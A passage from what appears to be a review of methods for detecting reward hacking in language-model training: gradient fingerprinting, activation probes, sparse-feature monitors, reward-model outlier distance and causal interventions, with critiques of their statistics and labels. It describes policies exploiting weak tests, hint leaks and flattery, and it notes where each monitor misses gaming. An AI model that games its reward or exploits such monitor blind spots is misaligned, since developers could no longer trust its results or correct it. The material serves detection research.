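With d⁺ = 0.9 and d⁻ = 0.4, for example, the score is about 0.62.

On multiple-choice logic questions, the method reached an F1 of about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 40% for a text monitor. On programming problems, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 10%. On mathematics, the method scored 77% at training step 5, 67% at step 15 and 16% at step 20, when 92% of responses were gamed. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it fails when nearly all responses belong in one cluster.

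An F1 score also depends on how common gaming is and whether the detector is meant to find gamed or honest responses. When 92% of responses are gamed, calling them all honest gives an F1 of 15% for finding honest responses, and calling them all gamed gives 96% for finding gamed ones. The 16% at step 20 is therefore about what a detector would score by ignoring the fingerprints and calling every response honest. On the logic questions, 78% of responses were gamed by step 30. Calling every response gamed would score 88% for finding gamed responses but would find no honest ones, so the reported 80% is impressive only if honest responses are the target.

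Wang and colleagues consider late detection less useful because a developer should intervene before gaming takes over. But a developer auditing a finished policy may be doing so after gaming has already taken over.

### Where the labels come from

The fingerprints alone cannot establish that a response was gamed. For mathematics and programming, Wang and colleagues labelled responses by replacing the correct hint in the prompt with a wrong one. They called a response honest if the policy was right with both hints, and reward hacking if it was right only with the correct hint. The claim that the fingerprints detect gaming is only as strong as this counterfactual test. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* used the same test for its hints.

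The labels for the logic questions are weaker because they rely on GPT-5's judgment of whether the written reasoning supported the answer. A right answer with faulty reasoning counted as hacking. The 80% therefore measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the text. The text monitor in the comparison was Qwen2.5-72B, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap by reading the same text.

Inspecting 16 examples per cluster was enough to tell which cluster was more honest, but not how honest it was. At step 150 of the programming run, the inspecting model labeled all 16 examples from the more honest cluster as honest. Based on the hint swaps, about 55% of that cluster was honest, compared with 8.5% of the other. A developer who trusted the cluster's label would have accepted many gamed programs as honest.

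Filtering can help even when the labels are imperfect. Wang and colleagues stopped training before gaming became dominant, sampled responses with correct final answers, removed the suspicious ones, and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. The table shows accuracy when a policy could not rely on the hint.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
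| TRACE filter | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fingerprint filter | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without hints | 48.4% | 36.5% |

The tests contained 440 mathematics and 271 programming problems, so the two-point lead over TRACE in mathematics could easily be due to chance. The eight-point lead in programming is more convincing. A developer who filters training data this way needs a different method to evaluate the result, because filtering selects responses that the detector fails to flag.

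### Probes and sparse features

An *activation* is one of the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A *linear probe* uses a weighted sum of activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's behaviour. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

Beigi and colleagues built a simple probe from the model's activations just before it replied to direct questions about programs. They averaged the activations for programs on which its replies had scored high for, say, exploit reasoning, and subtracted the average for programs on which its replies had scored low. The difference gives a direction, and the probe score is how far a new set of activations points in that direction.

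The probe for exploit reasoning ranked the high-scoring example above the low-scoring one in 85% of pairs, and in 81% when the test examples came from a kind of exploit left out when building the probe. The probe for recognising what the tests accept did so in 90% and 86% of pairs, respectively. The labels came from AI judges who scored the model's own replies, so these results mainly show that the activations predict what the model is about to write about a program.

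The probes detected exploit reasoning from about step 96, well before hacks reached a sustained 25% of rollouts at about step 164. A combined score from the direct questions also helped predict later hacking at checkpoints that would have looked safe from current behaviour alone. Among checkpoints where hacks were under 5% of rollouts, those with high scores averaged 37% hacks 20 steps later.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained a classifier to tell the two copies apart using features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. On models trained on mixtures of the two datasets, the classifier's F1 against GPT-4o's labels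 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

This evidence is correlational. The two datasets differ in subject and style as well as in reward hacking, so the classifier may partly detect which data a model was trained on. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples, but we would expect that whether it detects reward hacking or the data's subject and style. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on equally unusual but honest examples.

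Sparse features can also describe the reward itself. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and expresses its score as a weighted sum of feature activations. A large positive weight on flattery, for example, would mean that flattery earns reward. A developer would still have to check whether the policy had learned to flatter.

### Outliers in a reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* looks inside the reward model instead of the policy. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers, z. Training encourages z to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. The researchers then measure how unusual each response is compared with responses from the model before reinforcement learning:

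D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of z for the earlier responses. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if it is in a direction that normally varies little. With only one number, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a response at 6 would have a distance of 3.

Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the earlier ones. The pattern appeared with four language models and 15 datasets, but the researchers did not see it in standard reward models. They propose measuring the severity of the gaming by the share of responses that are significant outliers, for instance at p < 0.01.

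The distance does not require a list of known exploits, but it can only detect exploits that InfoRM represents as unusual, so it may miss a wrong answer written in an ordinary style. A policy that isn't gaming its reward could also produce outliers if it learns a new way of answering. Outliers correlated with apparent gaming, as labeled by GPT-4, in these runs, but no intervention established that exploiting the reward made a response an outlier.

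### Changing internal states

Researchers get causal evidence by altering a model's activations or weights and observing how its behavior changes. Beigi and colleagues removed the part of the activations that pointed in their three probe directions, and the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, or directions built from shuffled labels, had less effect. Accuracy on coding questions without an evaluator fell only slightly, from 61% to 59%.

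This shows that the directions influence gaming, but the model may not have solved the tasks it would otherwise have gamed. Ordinary failures increased, and programs that passed the weak tests and partly solved the task became less common. Beigi and colleagues therefore do not present the intervention as a remedy without drawbacks.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* used interventions to examine why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on random or incorrect rewards. The paper compared MATH-500, much of which the model could recite, with LiveMathBench, which it could not. During training with incorrect rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. LLaMA and OLMo, which showed no signs of having memorised the test, assigned lower probability to both.

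The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. They then restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly hardly changed. Accuracy on the corresponding LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70%. These controls make it unlikely that the layers simply support all mathematics.

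However, the untrained model already scored 78% on the "leaked" questions, which were supposedly ones it had got wrong. Chance or a difference in set-up must have affected the selection. Training therefore added only 20 points on this subset, and restoring the layers removed 12 of them.

The researchers also built an audit that intervenes only on suspicious questions. A probe scores each question, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the audit halves the activity of 50 selected neurons in layer 19. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of control questions would exceed it.

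| Questions | Audit intervened | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100.0% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36.0% | 35.0% |

The intervention made the model lose 19 of its 128 correct answers on MATH-500. The reported p-value of about 0.000004 comes from a test that assumes gains and losses are equally likely when the intervention has no effect. But every answer was correct beforehand, so only losses were possible, and any disturbance might have caused some. Halving 50 randomly chosen neurons on the same 79 questions would be a better comparison.

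The fresh benchmarks cannot fill this gap, because the audit almost never intervened on them. The probe raised only three false alarms in 330 questions on these benchmarks. The restored weights and the controls on other models suggest that memory contributed to the gain on MATH-500, but the audit does not show that memory explains most of it.

### Unknown exploits and false alarms

Clustering methods could in principle find a loophole that nobody had suspected, but *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* provides weak evidence that they would. In the discovery it reports, the researchers split responses into two groups by TRACE score, and a language model that compared the groups correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers. However, the model's prompt had already explained that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment does show that TRACE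 can separate the two groups.

Beigi and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer because they tested probes on unseen exploits. But all three kinds of exploit worked against the same sort of programming test, so a probe that detects them may not detect a medical answer that lists irrelevant facts to satisfy a rubric.

Internal evidence can also signal gaming when there is none. Beigi and colleagues switched one gaming policy to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacks fell from 40% of rollouts to 3%, but the policy's score on direct questions about exploits stayed near 0.73, because it could still explain the exploits even though it rarely used them. The high score was a useful warning, since gaming returned to 25% within 22 steps after they restored the flawed reward, but it did not show that the policy was gaming at the time.

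Gradient fingerprinting flags gaming even when every response in a run is honest, because k-means always produces two clusters and the labelling rule always labels one of them as gaming. A developer can avoid this mistake by allowing both clusters to be labelled honest, or by checking some responses from each with a counterfactual test.

Published results rarely include a detector's false-alarm rate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports one for a small separate network that reads records of agents' actions, not the policy's activations. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the network caught 83% of gamed ones, compared with 71% for an AI judge. If 20 of 1,000 runs were gamed, most alarms would be false, as with the Evaluator Stress Test. But a developer could run counterfactual tests on about 66 flagged runs instead of all 1,000, though this would miss about three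 gamed ones.
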